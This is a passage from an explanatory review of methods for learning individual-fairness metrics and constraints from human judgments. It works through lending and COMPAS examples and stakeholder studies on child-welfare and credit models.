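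For criminal history alone, more than half the ratings accepted opposite classifications for people the researchers had selected as similar, so by the study's own reasoning the starting function was already poor. Participants may have cared about differences that the function treated as small. In one example pair, both defendants had 15 previous arrests, but one had a single conviction and the other had two.

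### Learning a metric with little human input

In *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) assume that people mostly agree about what is fair in many settings. Their first method, FACE, takes a group of examples that should count as alike, finds the main ways in which they vary, and ignores those variations when measuring the distance between examples. They applied it to numerical representations of words, using 1,200 popular baby names as the group. The only human judgment was that a name should not matter in tasks such as screening résumés. The metric removed five of seven unwanted associations, such as those linking European-American names with pleasant words, but did not remove a link between male terms and mathematics.

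Their other method, EXPLORE, learns a Mahalanobis distance from pairs labelled comparable or not comparable. The labels can come from people, but in a test on the Adult income data the researchers generated them automatically, labelling a man and a woman in the same income class comparable and any two people in different income classes not comparable. Classifiers trained with this metric gave more consistent predictions when the researchers changed a person's recorded marital relationship, sex or race, but balanced accuracy fell from 82.9% to about 79%. These labels build existing inequality into the metric. If discrimination keeps a woman's income below $50,000, she is labelled not comparable to an equally skilled man who earns more than that.

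FACE works best when a group's members differ only in irrelevant ways, while EXPLORE handles inconsistent examples better. Both require a person to decide what to ignore, even if nobody answers a survey.

### Do the answers come from one distance?

All these methods fit a single distance to people's answers. Ilvento's basic version also assumes that arbiters agree with one another, do not change their minds and never contradict themselves. A relaxed version allows small errors and lets arbiters answer "too close to call", but it still requires one underlying metric.

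Psychologists have long had evidence that people's similarity judgments don't behave like distances. *Good Recognition is Non-Metric* (2013) describes Amos Tversky's finding that these judgments depend on context and direction, so A can seem more like B than B seems like A. A Mahalanobis distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot represent this asymmetry. Tversky and Itamar Gati later found that people's judgments violated the triangle inequality. Their test needed an extra assumption about how distances add up, because adding a large enough constant to every distance always makes the inequality hold without changing their order.

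Violations of the triangle inequality would undermine Ilvento's guarantee. Suppose the arbiter places Ana 0.05 from Ben and 0.32 from Chloe, but places Ben and Chloe only 0.20 apart. With Ana as the reference person, the estimated distance between Ben and Chloe is 0.32 − 0.05 = 0.27, so a model could give them a larger score gap than the arbiter would accept. Adding 0.07 to every distance would restore the triangle inequality, but it would also permit larger score gaps for every pair.

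Context causes similar problems for text. *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (Dorner, Peychev and colleagues, 2022) studies classifiers that detect toxic comments. The researchers generated pairs of sentences that mention different demographic groups and asked crowdworkers whether a classifier should treat them alike. The workers agreed for more than 75% of the pairs. But replacing one word can change a sentence's meaning, as when "old" becomes "gay" in a complaint about a film. The researchers therefore trained a language model to read both sentences together and predict the workers' answers, without assuming a Mahalanobis distance.

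People's answers may also change over time. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, and answered some of the same questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They changed their answers to controversial cases 10% to 18% of the time on average, and more often when they found the choice difficult. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found rates of 6% to 20% among 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Both studies measured moral choices, so the rates for similarity judgments could be higher or lower.

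The Bradley–Terry model accounts for random inconsistency on close calls, and more answers can average it out. A change in how someone weighs the features is harder to handle. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and found that the models differed more when the sessions were further apart. Some participants came to rely on fewer features. If an arbiter gives debt a weight of 1.5 one week and 0.5 the next, a method that pools the answers might estimate a weight near 1, which doesn't match the arbiter's view in either week.

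A fitting algorithm produces a metric even if the respondent's judgments don't follow one. Researchers can check for this by repeating questions on different days, reversing the direction of comparisons, and testing whether the fitted metric predicts answers that weren't used to fit it. *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (2023) develops indices that help show what kind of distance, if any, fits a set of triplet answers. If the answers fail these checks, collecting more of them will not produce a trustworthy metric. Researchers can instead use a more flexible model of similarity, or keep the judgments about particular pairs without turning them into a distance.

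## Training a model on judgments about pairs of people

A lender that cannot trust a fitted distance can still use people's judgments about particular pairs of applicants. Jung and colleagues train a model to respect such judgments directly. They believe that people often cannot explain their idea of fairness but can recognise unfair treatment in a specific case. In one of their examples, an umpire penalised Serena Williams in the 2018 US Open final, and another player, James Blake, tweeted that he had said worse without getting a penalty. Blake gave no general rule, but his comment implies that Williams deserved treatment at least as good as his.

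### From answers to constraints

The four possible answers about a pair translate into constraints on each person's chance of a favourable decision, h:

| Answer about Ana and Ben | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Treat them the same | h(Ana) ≤ h(Ben) and h(Ben) ≤ h(Ana) |
| Treat Ben at least as well as Ana | h(Ana) ≤ h(Ben) |
| Treat Ana at least as well as Ben | h(Ben) ≤ h(Ana) |
| No constraint | None |

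A similarity metric cannot represent the two middle answers, because it limits the gap between two people's scores but does not specify whose should be higher. The answers don't have to fit any similarity metric, and stakeholders can contradict each other. If one person wants Ana treated at least as well as Ben and another wants the reverse, the model can satisfy both by giving Ana and Ben the same chance.

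Nobody judges whether Ana should get a loan. Jung and colleagues use the data to decide that, because they see fairness as equal treatment and justice as correct treatment. They illustrate the difference with the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who reportedly said that the police at a campus protest had acted unjustly, by hitting people without provocation, but not unfairly, because they did it to everyone. A lender that refuses every applicant would therefore satisfy any judgments people made about pairs, which is the weakness Fleisher found in the Lipschitz condition.

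### How much violation to allow

Satisfying every answer exactly is usually too costly, so Jung and colleagues relax the constraints in two ways. The parameter γ is the largest gap that the model may leave in the wrong direction before it counts as a violation. The parameter η limits the average violation beyond γ, with each constraint weighted by w, the share of stakeholders who asked for it:

average of w × max(0, gap − γ) ≤ η

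Suppose Ana's chance of a loan is 0.80 and Ben's is 0.70, and three of five stakeholders say the lender must treat Ben at least as well as Ana. If γ is 0.05, the gap of 0.10 exceeds it by 0.05, and the weighted violation is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. If the stakeholders judged ten possible constraints and the model breaks no others, the average violation is 0.003. The model passes if η is 0.005. It fails if η is 0.002, but the lender could then comply by raising Ben's chance to about 0.717.

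Setting η to zero gives every stakeholder a veto, because any gap above γ breaks the rule, even if only one person in a hundred asked for the constraint. A larger η lets the lender override some answers, and overriding answers that few people gave uses up less of the allowance.

### Training as a game

To find the most accurate model within these limits, Jung and colleagues set up a game between a learner and a penaliser. In each round, the penaliser sets a penalty for breaking each constraint, and the learner picks the model with the lowest total of prediction errors and penalties. The penaliser then raises the penalties for constraints that the model broke and lowers the penalties for those it more than satisfied.

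In a dataset of 200 applicants, each wrong prediction adds 1/200, or 0.005, to the error rate. Suppose Ana would repay, Ben would not, and the constraint is that Ben must have at least as good a chance of approval as Ana. With no penalty, the learner approves Ana and refuses Ben. A penalty weight of λ on the constraint adds λ to the loss from approving Ana and subtracts λ from the loss from approving Ben. Once λ passes 0.005, the learner refuses Ana and approves Ben instead. The constraint is now more than satisfied, so λ falls and the learner switches back.

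The final model picks at random from the models of all the rounds, so this switching gives Ana and Ben nearly the same chance. If γ is 0.05 and η is zero, the learner must make at least 0.95 errors on average for these two people, when it could otherwise have made none. A constraint must reduce accuracy in this way if the two people have different outcomes, but not necessarily if they have the same outcome.

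The charges only change the penalty for approving or refusing each person, so the learner can use any training method that accepts unequal penalties. Jung and colleagues prove that if this method always finds the model with the lowest total penalty, the game comes as close as desired to the most accurate model that meets the limits. They also prove that, given enough applicants and answers, the average violation among new applicants will be close to the average in the training data. More complex models need more applicants and answers. As with Rothblum and Yona's approximate fairness, the average can be low even if the model treats a few people badly.

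### Adding a group constraint

Jung and colleagues point out that their algorithm can combine these answers with group fairness. The penaliser would need one more penalty weight, for the gap between groups. Suppose the lender wants approval rates within 10 percentage points of each other, and the model approves 50% of group A and 32% of group B. With 100 people in each group, a weight of 0.2 on the excess gap adds 0.002 to the learner's loss for each approval in group A and subtracts 0.002 for each approval in group B. If each error adds 0.005 to the loss, a learner that knows applicants' groups and chances of repaying would approve people in group A above a 70% chance and people in group B above 30%.

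With these separate thresholds, the lender would refuse Dana and approve Eli, although both scored 0.55. If a stakeholder says that the lender must treat them the same, training adds a separate penalty for treating them differently, which pushes their decisions back together. The limits on the two kinds of violation determine which fairness requirement is relaxed, so someone still has to choose those limits.

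### What 43 students asked for

Jung and colleagues tried the method with 43 undergraduates at a research university. Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data, with each defendant's sex, age, race, criminal history and current charge, but not whether the defendant had reoffended. The researchers gave the students no guidance about fairness. The students judged only whether a model should treat the two defendants equally, so the study didn't test answers that put one person ahead of the other. The researchers trained a separate model on each student's answers, setting η to 0 and varying γ from 0 to 1.

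The loss in accuracy differed greatly between students. The most accurate unconstrained model was wrong 32% of the time, and the worst constrained model was wrong 50% of the time. For some students, the researchers could remove most of the unfairness with only a slight increase in errors. For others, the trade-off was no better than mixing the best model's predictions with random guesses.

Students who asked for more constraints tended to get less accurate models, with a correlation of 0.69 when γ was 0.3. But error rates still varied by nearly 8 percentage points among the models of students who asked for about 16 constraints. The number of constraints between defendants with different outcomes predicted error less well, with a correlation of 0.49, even though satisfying such a constraint must reduce accuracy on that pair.

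The simplicity of the model may explain this. Fifty pairs include at most 100 of the 5,829 defendants, so a flexible model could satisfy a student's answers by changing the predictions for fewer than 2% of defendants. The researchers used a linear rule on a few features, which usually cannot make the predictions for two defendants more similar without also changing the predictions for many others. A few answers can therefore influence the treatment of people whom the student never saw, but satisfying those answers also increases the error rate. An error rate of 50% is probably higher than necessary. Since 46% of the defendants reoffended, a model that predicted that nobody would reoffend would treat every pair equally and be wrong only 46% of the time.

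The researchers then combined all 1,432 constraints, set γ to zero and varied η. They matched the unconstrained model's accuracy by allowing an average violation of about 25%, and concluded that roughly a quarter of the constraints caused all the difficulty. The result also means that the most accurate model already satisfied about three-quarters of the students' constraints, so a court that dropped the difficult quarter to preserve accuracy would end up with the model it would have used without consulting them.

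The gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants tended to be smaller when the model had to follow the students' answers more strictly. The relationship was much weaker for other pairs of racial groups. These are correlations across values of γ and don't show how much the gap narrowed. Part of the effect may come from strict constraints making all predictions more alike, which would narrow the gap whatever the students thought about race.

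The students were not people whom COMPAS had assessed, and Jung and colleagues warn against using the results to change the tool. They present the study as a template for research with stakeholders such as prison inmates. They also measured accuracy and fairness on the same records they used for training, so they did not test how well the answers carry over to new defendants.

### A graph of equally deserving people

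The game requires a new training procedure, whereas in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum use people's judgments to change the data, so a developer can train any ordinary classifier on it. They record the judgments in a fairness graph, in which each point is a person and a link joins two people judged to deserve the same treatment.

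They suggest several ways to build the graph. People can judge pairs directly, or they can rate each person's suitability for the task, and the graph then links everyone with the same rating. Some people are hard to compare because they belong to very different groups. For example, successful researchers in programming languages usually have fewer citations than successful researchers in machine learning. A recruiter could rank each field separately, and the graph would then link the top tenth of one field to the top tenth of the other, and so on down the rankings.

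The method then gives each person i a new set of features, z<sub>i</sub>, by minimising:

(1 − v) × Σ N<sub>ij</sub>‖z<sub>i</sub> − z<sub>j</sub>‖² + v × Σ G<sub>ij</sub>‖z<sub>i</sub> − z<sub>j</sub>‖²

N<sub>ij</sub> is large if people i and j are close neighbours in the original data, excluding the sensitive attribute, and G<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if the graph links them. The weight v sets how much the judgments matter compared with the original data. An extra condition stops the method from giving everyone the same features. Each new feature is a weighted sum of the old ones, so the lender can compute it for new applicants without asking anyone to judge them.

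To test their method, the researchers collected residents' ratings of local safety, from one to five stars, for about 1,500 of some 2,000 US communities. They linked communities with similar average ratings and predicted which were violent. Their method was the only one tested that made predictions for linked communities more alike. It also made error rates similar in mostly white communities and other communities, but it lost some accuracy. Consistency across links was 68% with all the ratings and still 59% with only 10% of them. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings may be biased, because residents tend to think well of their own neighbourhoods.

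Lahoti and colleagues built their COMPAS graph without judgments about pairs of people, because they thought it virtually impossible for a person to compare Black defendants with others without repeating historical bias. Instead, they ranked each group separately by COMPAS score and linked people at the same rank. The resulting model flagged nearly equal shares of each group. This is expected, because treating people of equal rank alike leads to statistical parity, as in Xu and Strohmer's correction. The choice to compare ranks therefore determined who should be treated alike, which stakeholders' answers were supposed to determine.

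### An auditor who only flags violations

Both methods collect judgments before training, when nobody knows which applicants the model will treat badly. Alternatively, an auditor can watch the model's decisions and object to unfair ones. *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (Gillen, Jung and colleagues, 2018) studies a lender that sees a few applicants in each round and sets each one's chance of a loan. An auditor then points out every pair whose chances differ by more than the distance between them, without saying by how much. The auditor represents a regulator who recognises unfairness but cannot write down a metric.

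The lender tracks every metric consistent with the objections so far. If it acts on a metric near the middle of this set, each objection rules out a large share of the possibilities. Acting on the metric that allows the most profitable decisions earns the lender more if that metric is right, but finding out that it is wrong teaches the lender little. Gillen and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that achieves both fast learning and high returns. Not counting very small violations, the upper bound on the number of unfair decisions grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so it at most doubles between a thousand rounds and a million. The lender's average return also approaches that of the best fair policy.

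This guarantee requires the auditor to report every violation and to judge similarity by a Mahalanobis distance. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (Bechavod, Jung and Wu, 2020) drops both requirements. Its auditor reports one unfair pair per round, if there is one, and can use any standard of similarity, even one that changes between rounds.

The algorithm turns each objection into training data. If the auditor objects to Ana's score of 0.80 and Ben's of 0.70, the lender adds copies of Ana's record labeled "refuse" and copies of Ben's labeled "approve". A model that fits these records well must lower Ana's score, raise Ben's, or both. With ten applicants per round and an auditor who overlooks any excess below 0.1, the guarantee requires at least 110 copies of each, so the copies from one objection count for more in training than all ten real applicants.

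The weaker assumptions lead to a weaker guarantee. The limit on rounds with violations grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so going from a thousand rounds to a million multiplies it by about 32. The share of rounds with violations still falls over time, but slowly. If the lender in the example above chooses among 1,000 possible models, the limit for the simplest version of the algorithm exceeds the number of rounds for roughly the first 100,000 rounds. The limit therefore guarantees nothing until the lender has judged about a million applicants, although the algorithm may do much better in practice.

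An earlier version of the proof contained an error, and the corrected bound on violations needs the extra assumption that some model that is fair in every round predicts at least as well as the lender's models over the rounds without objections. Bechavod and colleagues expect this to hold roughly when the auditor's views fit the prediction task or when applicants are similar from round to round. The assumption is least likely to hold, and a lender would most need the guarantee, when fairness and accuracy conflict.

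The auditor must also catch a violation in every round that contains one. Someone checking by eye would overlook some pairs in a large round, since 10 applicants form 45 pairs but 50 form 1,225. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) extends the approach to a panel of auditors, each of whom reports violations of their own standard. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024) gives new efficient algorithms, including some for lenders that receive only partial information.

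### Asking separately about similarity and tolerance

An auditor's objection to a pair doesn't show whether they consider the two people nearly identical or just dislike a large gap between their scores. Shah separates these questions by first asking annotators which pairs of COMPAS defendants a risk assessment should treat similarly (see the previous section), then asking another group how large a score gap is acceptable between similar defendants.

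This second study recruited 30 Black and 30 white respondents online. Each saw 200 pairs of defendants from their own racial group whom the fitted similarity metric counted as similar. The cards showed both defendants' risk scores and the gap between them but left out race, and respondents marked each gap as acceptable or not. For each respondent, Shah estimated the gap at which acceptance would fall to 50% and a stricter cut-off below which the respondent accepted at least 90% of the gaps.

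| | Black respondents | White respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps accepted overall | 42% | 50% |
| Median gap with 50% acceptance | 0.039 | 0.063 |
| Median stricter cut-off | 0.035 | 0.060 |
| Middle half of stricter cut-offs | 0.020 to 0.100 | 0.035 to 0.178 |

These tolerances are much smaller than the 0.35 that Xu and Strohmer's method needed to guarantee full statistical parity in the example with ten loan applicants. If people judged loans as these respondents judged risk scores, most would find a tolerance of 0.35 far too large.

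The study does not establish that the two groups of respondents differ. The interval for the difference between their median stricter cut-offs runs from −0.035 to 0.075, which includes zero, and the spread within each group is much larger than the difference between the groups. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because the two groups judged different defendants. The instructions also told respondents that an earlier phase had confirmed that the defendants were similar. Respondents who thought the defendants were not similar might have accepted a large gap for that reason, which would make their tolerance look higher than it was.

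### What tighter tolerances did to a model

Shah trained models with a penalty for exceeding either a loose tolerance of 0.10 for both groups of defendants or the group medians of 0.039 and 0.063. A Lipschitz penalty allowed larger score gaps between less similar defendants, while a threshold penalty used one limit for all similar pairs. The table shows how often similar pairs exceeded the median for their group. Brier loss is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, so lower is better. Giving everyone a score of 0.5 produces a loss of 0.25.

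| Model | Accuracy | Similar pairs over the limit | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz penalty, loose tolerance | 68.1% | 22.1% | 0.211 |
| Lipschitz penalty, survey tolerance | 67.2% | 3.4% | 0.218 |
| Threshold penalty, loose tolerance | 67.9% | 31.2% | 0.210 |
| Threshold penalty, survey tolerance | 67.8% | 16.1% | 0.212 |
| Lipschitz penalty, loose tolerance, scores compressed | 68.1% | 0% | 0.244 |

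Using the survey tolerances sharply reduced violations and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. However, the last row shows that a model can have a low violation rate and still treat similar people differently. Shah took the first model and moved every score nine-tenths of the way to 0.5, so that 0.80 became 0.53 and 0.30 became 0.48. No similar pair then exceeded the limit, but every decision at a cut-off of 0.5 stayed the same, so two similar defendants on either side of the cut-off would still get opposite decisions. The scores also lost most of their information, which raised the Brier loss but left accuracy unchanged.

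For training, Shah replaced sex and the severity of the charge with two COMPAS scores in the distance measure, so the distances no longer represented the annotators' judgments. The experiment therefore does not test whether any model meets the annotators' own standard.

### Changing scores before the standard is known

An organisation may have to adjust its model while it is still asking people what they want. Shah calculates how far scores must move to satisfy a standard, measured by the largest change to anyone's score. In one example, four people have scores of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and the current standard allows a gap of at most 0.33 between neighbours. The new standard will allow a gap of at most 0.17 for some neighbours, but nobody yet knows whether this limit will apply to the two outer pairs (the first two people and the last two) or to the middle two people.

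| What the scores must satisfy | New scores | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| Outer pairs only | 0.08, 0.25, 0.75, 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Middle pair only | 0, 0.42, 0.58, 1 | 0.08 |
| Outer pairs and the current standard | 0.17, 0.33, 0.67, 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Both possible new standards | 0.25, 0.42, 0.58, 0.75 | 0.25 |

Meeting either new standard alone requires a change of only 0.08. An organisation that acts before it knows which one applies has to meet both, which requires three times as much change because the changes add up along the chain of four people. Keeping the current standard can also require a larger change. Protecting the outer pairs with the smallest change widens the middle gap to 0.50, and bringing that gap back to 0.33 doubles the largest change.

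With n people, committing early can require a change up to n − 1 times as large as waiting would, and keeping the old standard can require one up to n/2 (rounded down) times as large. The example reaches both limits. These extremes occur only with long chains of very small tolerances. If every tolerance is at least 0.039, committing early requires a change at most 25 times as large, however many people there are. No change needs to exceed 0.5, because the organisation can always give everyone a score of 0.5.

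These results suggest asking who is similar before asking for precise tolerances. If the organisation learns that it should protect the outer pairs but doesn't learn how large a gap is acceptable, it can give both people in each of those pairs the same score. That moves scores by 0.17, which is twice the minimum but less than committing to both standards would. In a longer version of this example, Shah proves that the number of answers needed to identify the right pairs does not grow with the number of people. The number of tolerance answers needed to get close to the smallest possible change grows with the square of the number of people.

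### Comparisons that nobody made

All of Shah's constraints apply to pairs of people from the same community. A model could therefore give everyone in one community a score of 0 and everyone in the other a score of 1. Scores within each community would be identical, so the model would satisfy any tolerance that either set of respondents chose. Shah warns about this and notes that preventing it requires comparisons between communities or a separate group constraint.

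The other methods can supply comparisons across groups. Jung and colleagues drew pairs from all the defendants, so many of the students' constraints could link people of different races. Lahoti and colleagues' ranking method links only people in different groups, so this model would break every link in the graph. But Lahoti and colleagues trusted human judges least on comparisons across groups. Shah treats any rule for comparing communities as a further moral choice, which judgments about pairs within each community cannot settle.

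## Asking people to choose or define a metric

To learn how people think a model should treat one community relative to another, a researcher can show them the model's data and its results for groups and individuals, then ask what standard the model should meet. People can explain their reasons and say when a question confuses them. Sessions take an hour and a half or more, so these studies are small.

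### Three views of a child-welfare model

In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2021) tried this with a model based on a tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since 2016, the county's child-abuse hotline staff have seen an advisory risk score for each report before deciding whether to investigate. The researchers used synthetic records based on the county's data and reduced the score to high or low risk.

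Their interface has three views. The group view shows a bar chart and written description of any common performance measure for any groups the user picks. The case-by-case view puts two cases side by side, each on a card with the prediction above the features. The similarity view places a reference case at the left of a plot and arranges the others by distance from it. Users can change the weight of each feature in that distance and see how the order changes.

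Participants thought aloud while a researcher interviewed them. They first compared 14 fixed pairs of cases without seeing any predictions, starting with pairs that differed in one feature. At this stage they also judged three group criteria for each of five attributes: the child's age, the child's gender, the family's race, its use of public assistance, and the alleged perpetrator's gender. They then looked for unfair predictions among random pairs, and finally ranked the features that make two cases similar.

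Twelve people took part in sessions of about 90 minutes. Eight were social work students, five of whom had social work experience, and four were parents. The students and parents gave similar answers, but with so few people, only a very large difference could have shown up. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not interview parents who had dealt with the county's child welfare system, so the study leaves out the people with the most at stake.

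### What parents and social workers wanted

Equalized odds was the most popular group criterion, supported in 66.7% of answers. Statistical parity had 43.3%, and unawareness, which means leaving the attribute out of the model, had 41.7%. Participants usually gave the same answer about a criterion for at least four of the five attributes.

Opponents of unawareness often said an attribute was a real sign of risk, since a very young child, for example, cannot describe abuse. Supporters of unawareness worried that using race or gender would introduce existing prejudice. Many opponents of statistical parity expected base rates to differ between groups, and some thought forcing the rates to match would be a kind of manipulation.

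Participants who supported equalized odds mainly wanted accuracy to be both high and even across groups, but a model cannot always provide both. If a tool identifies 90% of high-risk infants and 70% of high-risk adolescents, and the developer cannot improve the second figure, equalized odds would require the tool to miss 20 more of every 100 high-risk infants. Participants generally rejected this kind of change. One endorsed equalized odds for all five attributes but did not want accuracy lowered. Another, however, was willing to lower accuracy for one group to match the other.

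The percentages also combine answers to different questions. Some participants thought the researchers were asking whether equal rates would be enough to make a model fair, some whether a fair model must have them, and others whether someone should force the model to have them. One participant thought similar rates would be ideal but answered "no" because a model could be fair without them. Cheng and colleagues conclude that researchers should state which meaning they intend in future questions.

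For each fixed pair, participants said whether the model should classify both cases the same way or mark only one as high risk. All 12 agreed on just one pair, in which one allegation was more serious, and at least ten agreed on five pairs. Most wanted equal treatment when the cases differed only in the child's gender, the family's race or the perpetrator's gender. When only the child's age differed, six prioritized the younger child and five wanted equal treatment.

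Some participants imagined the story behind each case, while others counted the differences. One chose a case because the factors favoured it by two to one. Comparisons became harder as the number of differences grew, even though the researchers showed only some of the more than 100 attributes used in real screening. Some participants called a prediction unfair only because they thought it was wrong. That is a problem for Jung and colleagues' training method, which takes judgments of fairness from people and judgments of correctness from the data.

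### Choosing features, metrics and thresholds for credit

In their 2025 credit study, *I think this is fair*, Luo and colleagues gave members of the public most of the decisions an expert makes in a fairness assessment. They recruited 30 people without AI training and analysed the answers of 26. The model predicted good or bad credit from the 20 features in the German Credit data and was right 76% of the time. Participants were not told how it would classify them personally.

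Each participant first chose which features the assessment should cover and ranked them. They then paired each feature with one of eight standard metrics or a definition of their own, and set the maximum unfairness they would accept, from 0% to 100%. Finally, they could change their ranking. Sessions lasted nearly two hours.

The participants produced 128 pairs of features and metrics. They chose counterfactual fairness 31 times, custom definitions 28 times, equal opportunity 20 times, conditional statistical parity and consistency 18 times each, and equalized odds 10 times. Nobody chose statistical parity. Most of the custom definitions combined existing metrics, such as equal opportunity with counterfactual fairness.

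Luo and colleagues identify six patterns in these decisions and contrast them with the usual practice of experts:

| Pattern | What participants did | Common expert practice |
|---|---|---|
| Broad choice of features | Chose about six each; 19 of the 20 features came up at least once | Check age, gender and perhaps foreign-worker status |
| Finer comparisons | Favoured individual metrics and narrower groups | Compare overall rates between groups |
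| Custom definitions | Used them in 28 of 128 pairs | Pick a standard metric |
| Metrics tailored to features | 20 of 26 people used more than one metric | Use one metric for every feature |
| Strict thresholds | Averaged 3.2% to 6% for four common pairings | Allow gaps of 10% or 20% |
| Changing priorities | 10 of 26 people revised their choices or ranking | Set priorities once |

The preference for counterfactual fairness should be interpreted cautiously, because the study used the cruder test described earlier, which changes one feature and leaves all the others the same. This test suits the eight participants who said they wanted to remove the influence of irrelevant features, such as whether an applicant had a registered telephone. But it can miss cases where other features that reflect gender put women at a disadvantage.

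The strict thresholds are also hard to interpret. A 5% tolerance might mean that one applicant in 20 gets a different decision when a feature changes, or that approval rates differ by five percentage points between groups. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the percentages may not be comparable across metrics. Participants also set the thresholds without having to give up any accuracy.

People may have chosen a variety of metrics partly because of how the task was designed. Cheng and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about three criteria and got consistent answers across attributes. The credit study offered nine options for each feature and asked for the best match, which encourages people to look for differences.

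### Turning an idea into a rule

In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (February 2026), Luo and colleagues asked 18 people with no AI training to describe fairness in their own words before showing them any metrics. The participants then turned their ideas into criteria for a credit model. They could use an existing metric, combine several, build a new formula from menus, or write rules about how the model uses each feature. If participants could not express an idea in the software, a researcher wrote code to test it during the session.

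One participant worried that historical prejudice would build a bias against women into the model. For two otherwise identical people, she said, "there shouldn't be any prediction difference if it's just based on gender". Her finished criterion had two parts, written here in the notation used earlier:

(1/N) × Σ 1{Ŷ(x, woman) = Ŷ(x, man)} = 1, and P(Ŷ=1 ∣ woman) = P(Ŷ=1 ∣ man)

Ŷ(x, woman) is the model's prediction for someone with features x who is recorded as a woman, and 1{…} equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. To check the first part, a computer changes each of the N applicants' recorded gender and finds the share whose prediction stays the same. For the second part, it compares the shares of women and men predicted to have good credit. The model must pass both parts, within the threshold the participant sets.

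The first part translates her sentence closely, but the second adds statistical parity, which the sentence does not imply. Suppose 75 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women have steady jobs, and a lender approves exactly those applicants. Changing an applicant's recorded gender would not change the decision, so the first part holds, but the approval rates are 75% for men and 30% for women. A lower bar for women could equalise the rates, but some women would then be refused if the data recorded them as men, which breaks the first part. To meet both, the lender would have to change how it uses job history. The participant thought an ideal model would satisfy every criterion, and the software let her require both parts without showing her the consequences.

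### How many criteria were new?

The 18 participants wrote 47 criteria, and Luo and colleagues count 32 of them, or 68%, as self-defined.

| How participants made the criterion | Criteria | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Used one existing metric | 15 | 8 |
| Combined existing metrics | 8 | 6 |
| Created a new outcome metric | 6 | 5 |
| Created a rule about how the model uses features | 18 | 12 |

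The last three rows add up to 32 criteria, so one metric from the list was often not enough, but not all 32 were new to the field. Eight combine listed metrics. Three of the six new outcome metrics use the false negative rate, a standard measure that the researchers had left off the list. Ten of the 18 rules about features only bar the model from using certain features. That leaves 11 criteria, such as a rule that credit history must influence the model more than any other feature.

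The ranking of metrics in the 2025 study describes only people who judged fairness by the model's results. The researchers excluded four participants who judged fairness by whether the model used features relevant to repayment, and they excluded some answers from three others who wanted to remove features from the model. When the 2026 study allowed such answers, two-thirds of participants gave them.

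Participants in the 2026 study averaged 88.9 out of 100 on a short test of fairness concepts, so most seem to have understood the material by the end, with a researcher's help. *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020) also tests understanding. It explains definitions of fairness in a hiring scenario, scores people's answers to questions about them, and examines how comprehension relates to their opinion of each definition. Without such a test, a researcher cannot tell whether someone who rejects a metric has understood it.

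### How presentation changes the answers

People who understand the facts may still respond differently when those facts are presented in another form. In *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023) ran experiments in which more than 1,500 people chose between models that would invest money. One model might return 50% to both men and women, and another 40% to men and 80% to women. The second has the higher average return but treats men worse. Participants chose the fairer model more often when they read the returns as text than when they saw bar charts.

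The researchers had predicted this because they thought written numbers make it easier to calculate a difference, while a chart draws attention to the tallest bar. Participants also tended to avoid a model labelled "biased", even when it was the fairer one. They tolerated more bias when investing for themselves than for a client. Participants were choosing investments, so the effects may be larger or smaller when people choose a fairness metric.

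The way data is presented also affects which features people will accept, and this matters for rules like those in the 2026 study. In *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) asked 80 people whether models for lending and for predicting reoffending should use particular features. People who saw the data as a scatterplot were less likely to include a feature than people who read a summary. They may have seen a reason for caution in the scatterplot, or they may have misread it, as people often do.

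Explanations can also direct attention to one kind of unfairness. Dodge, Liao and Zhang (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested four styles of explanation with more than 160 online workers. Some styles made a model seem less fair, and the styles differed in whether they were better at exposing problems across the whole model or in particular cases. Someone who sees only group charts may therefore miss the problems that individual fairness addresses. Cheng and colleagues reduce this risk by combining views, but their interface is still not neutral.

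The credit prototype also described each metric's strengths and limitations. Those descriptions probably helped people choose, but they may have discouraged people from choosing statistical parity. In the 2026 study, two participants included it in combined criteria. A researcher could measure the effects of the descriptions by randomly giving participants different descriptions of the same metrics.

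### When people see the consequences

A stated choice is more useful if the person still supports it after learning what it would do. The clearest evidence comes from the child-welfare interviews, where people who supported equalized odds often opposed lowering accuracy for one group to achieve it. A survey that asked only whether they supported equalized odds would have recorded them as supporters, and a developer might then have made the change they opposed.

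In the 2025 credit study, the researchers told participants that metrics can conflict and invited them to reconsider their rankings. Nine people reordered their features, most of them moving only one, and a tenth person replaced a feature. In the 2026 study, participants saw whether the existing model met their criteria. Neither study retrained the model to meet a participant's standard and then showed that participant who would gain or lose a loan, so we can tell little from the results about whether people would keep their choices after seeing those effects.

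People can change their answers for several reasons. Van Berkel and colleagues describe research in which an hour-long lecture and discussion on algorithmic fairness changed computer science students' views. They also describe an experiment in which online workers judged an algorithm to be fairer when it decided in their favour, even if it was severely biased against some groups. The students may have learned something relevant, while the workers seem to have judged according to their own interests. Both credit studies avoided this self-interest by not giving participants a personal result, but real applicants will receive one.

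Some people would change their answers if asked again, even without new information. Boerstler and colleagues point out that moral surveys usually question each person only once, which makes sense only if the answers are stable. A researcher could separate the effect of seeing consequences from ordinary inconsistency by questioning everyone twice and showing the consequences to only half of them in between.

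### Should the system exist at all?

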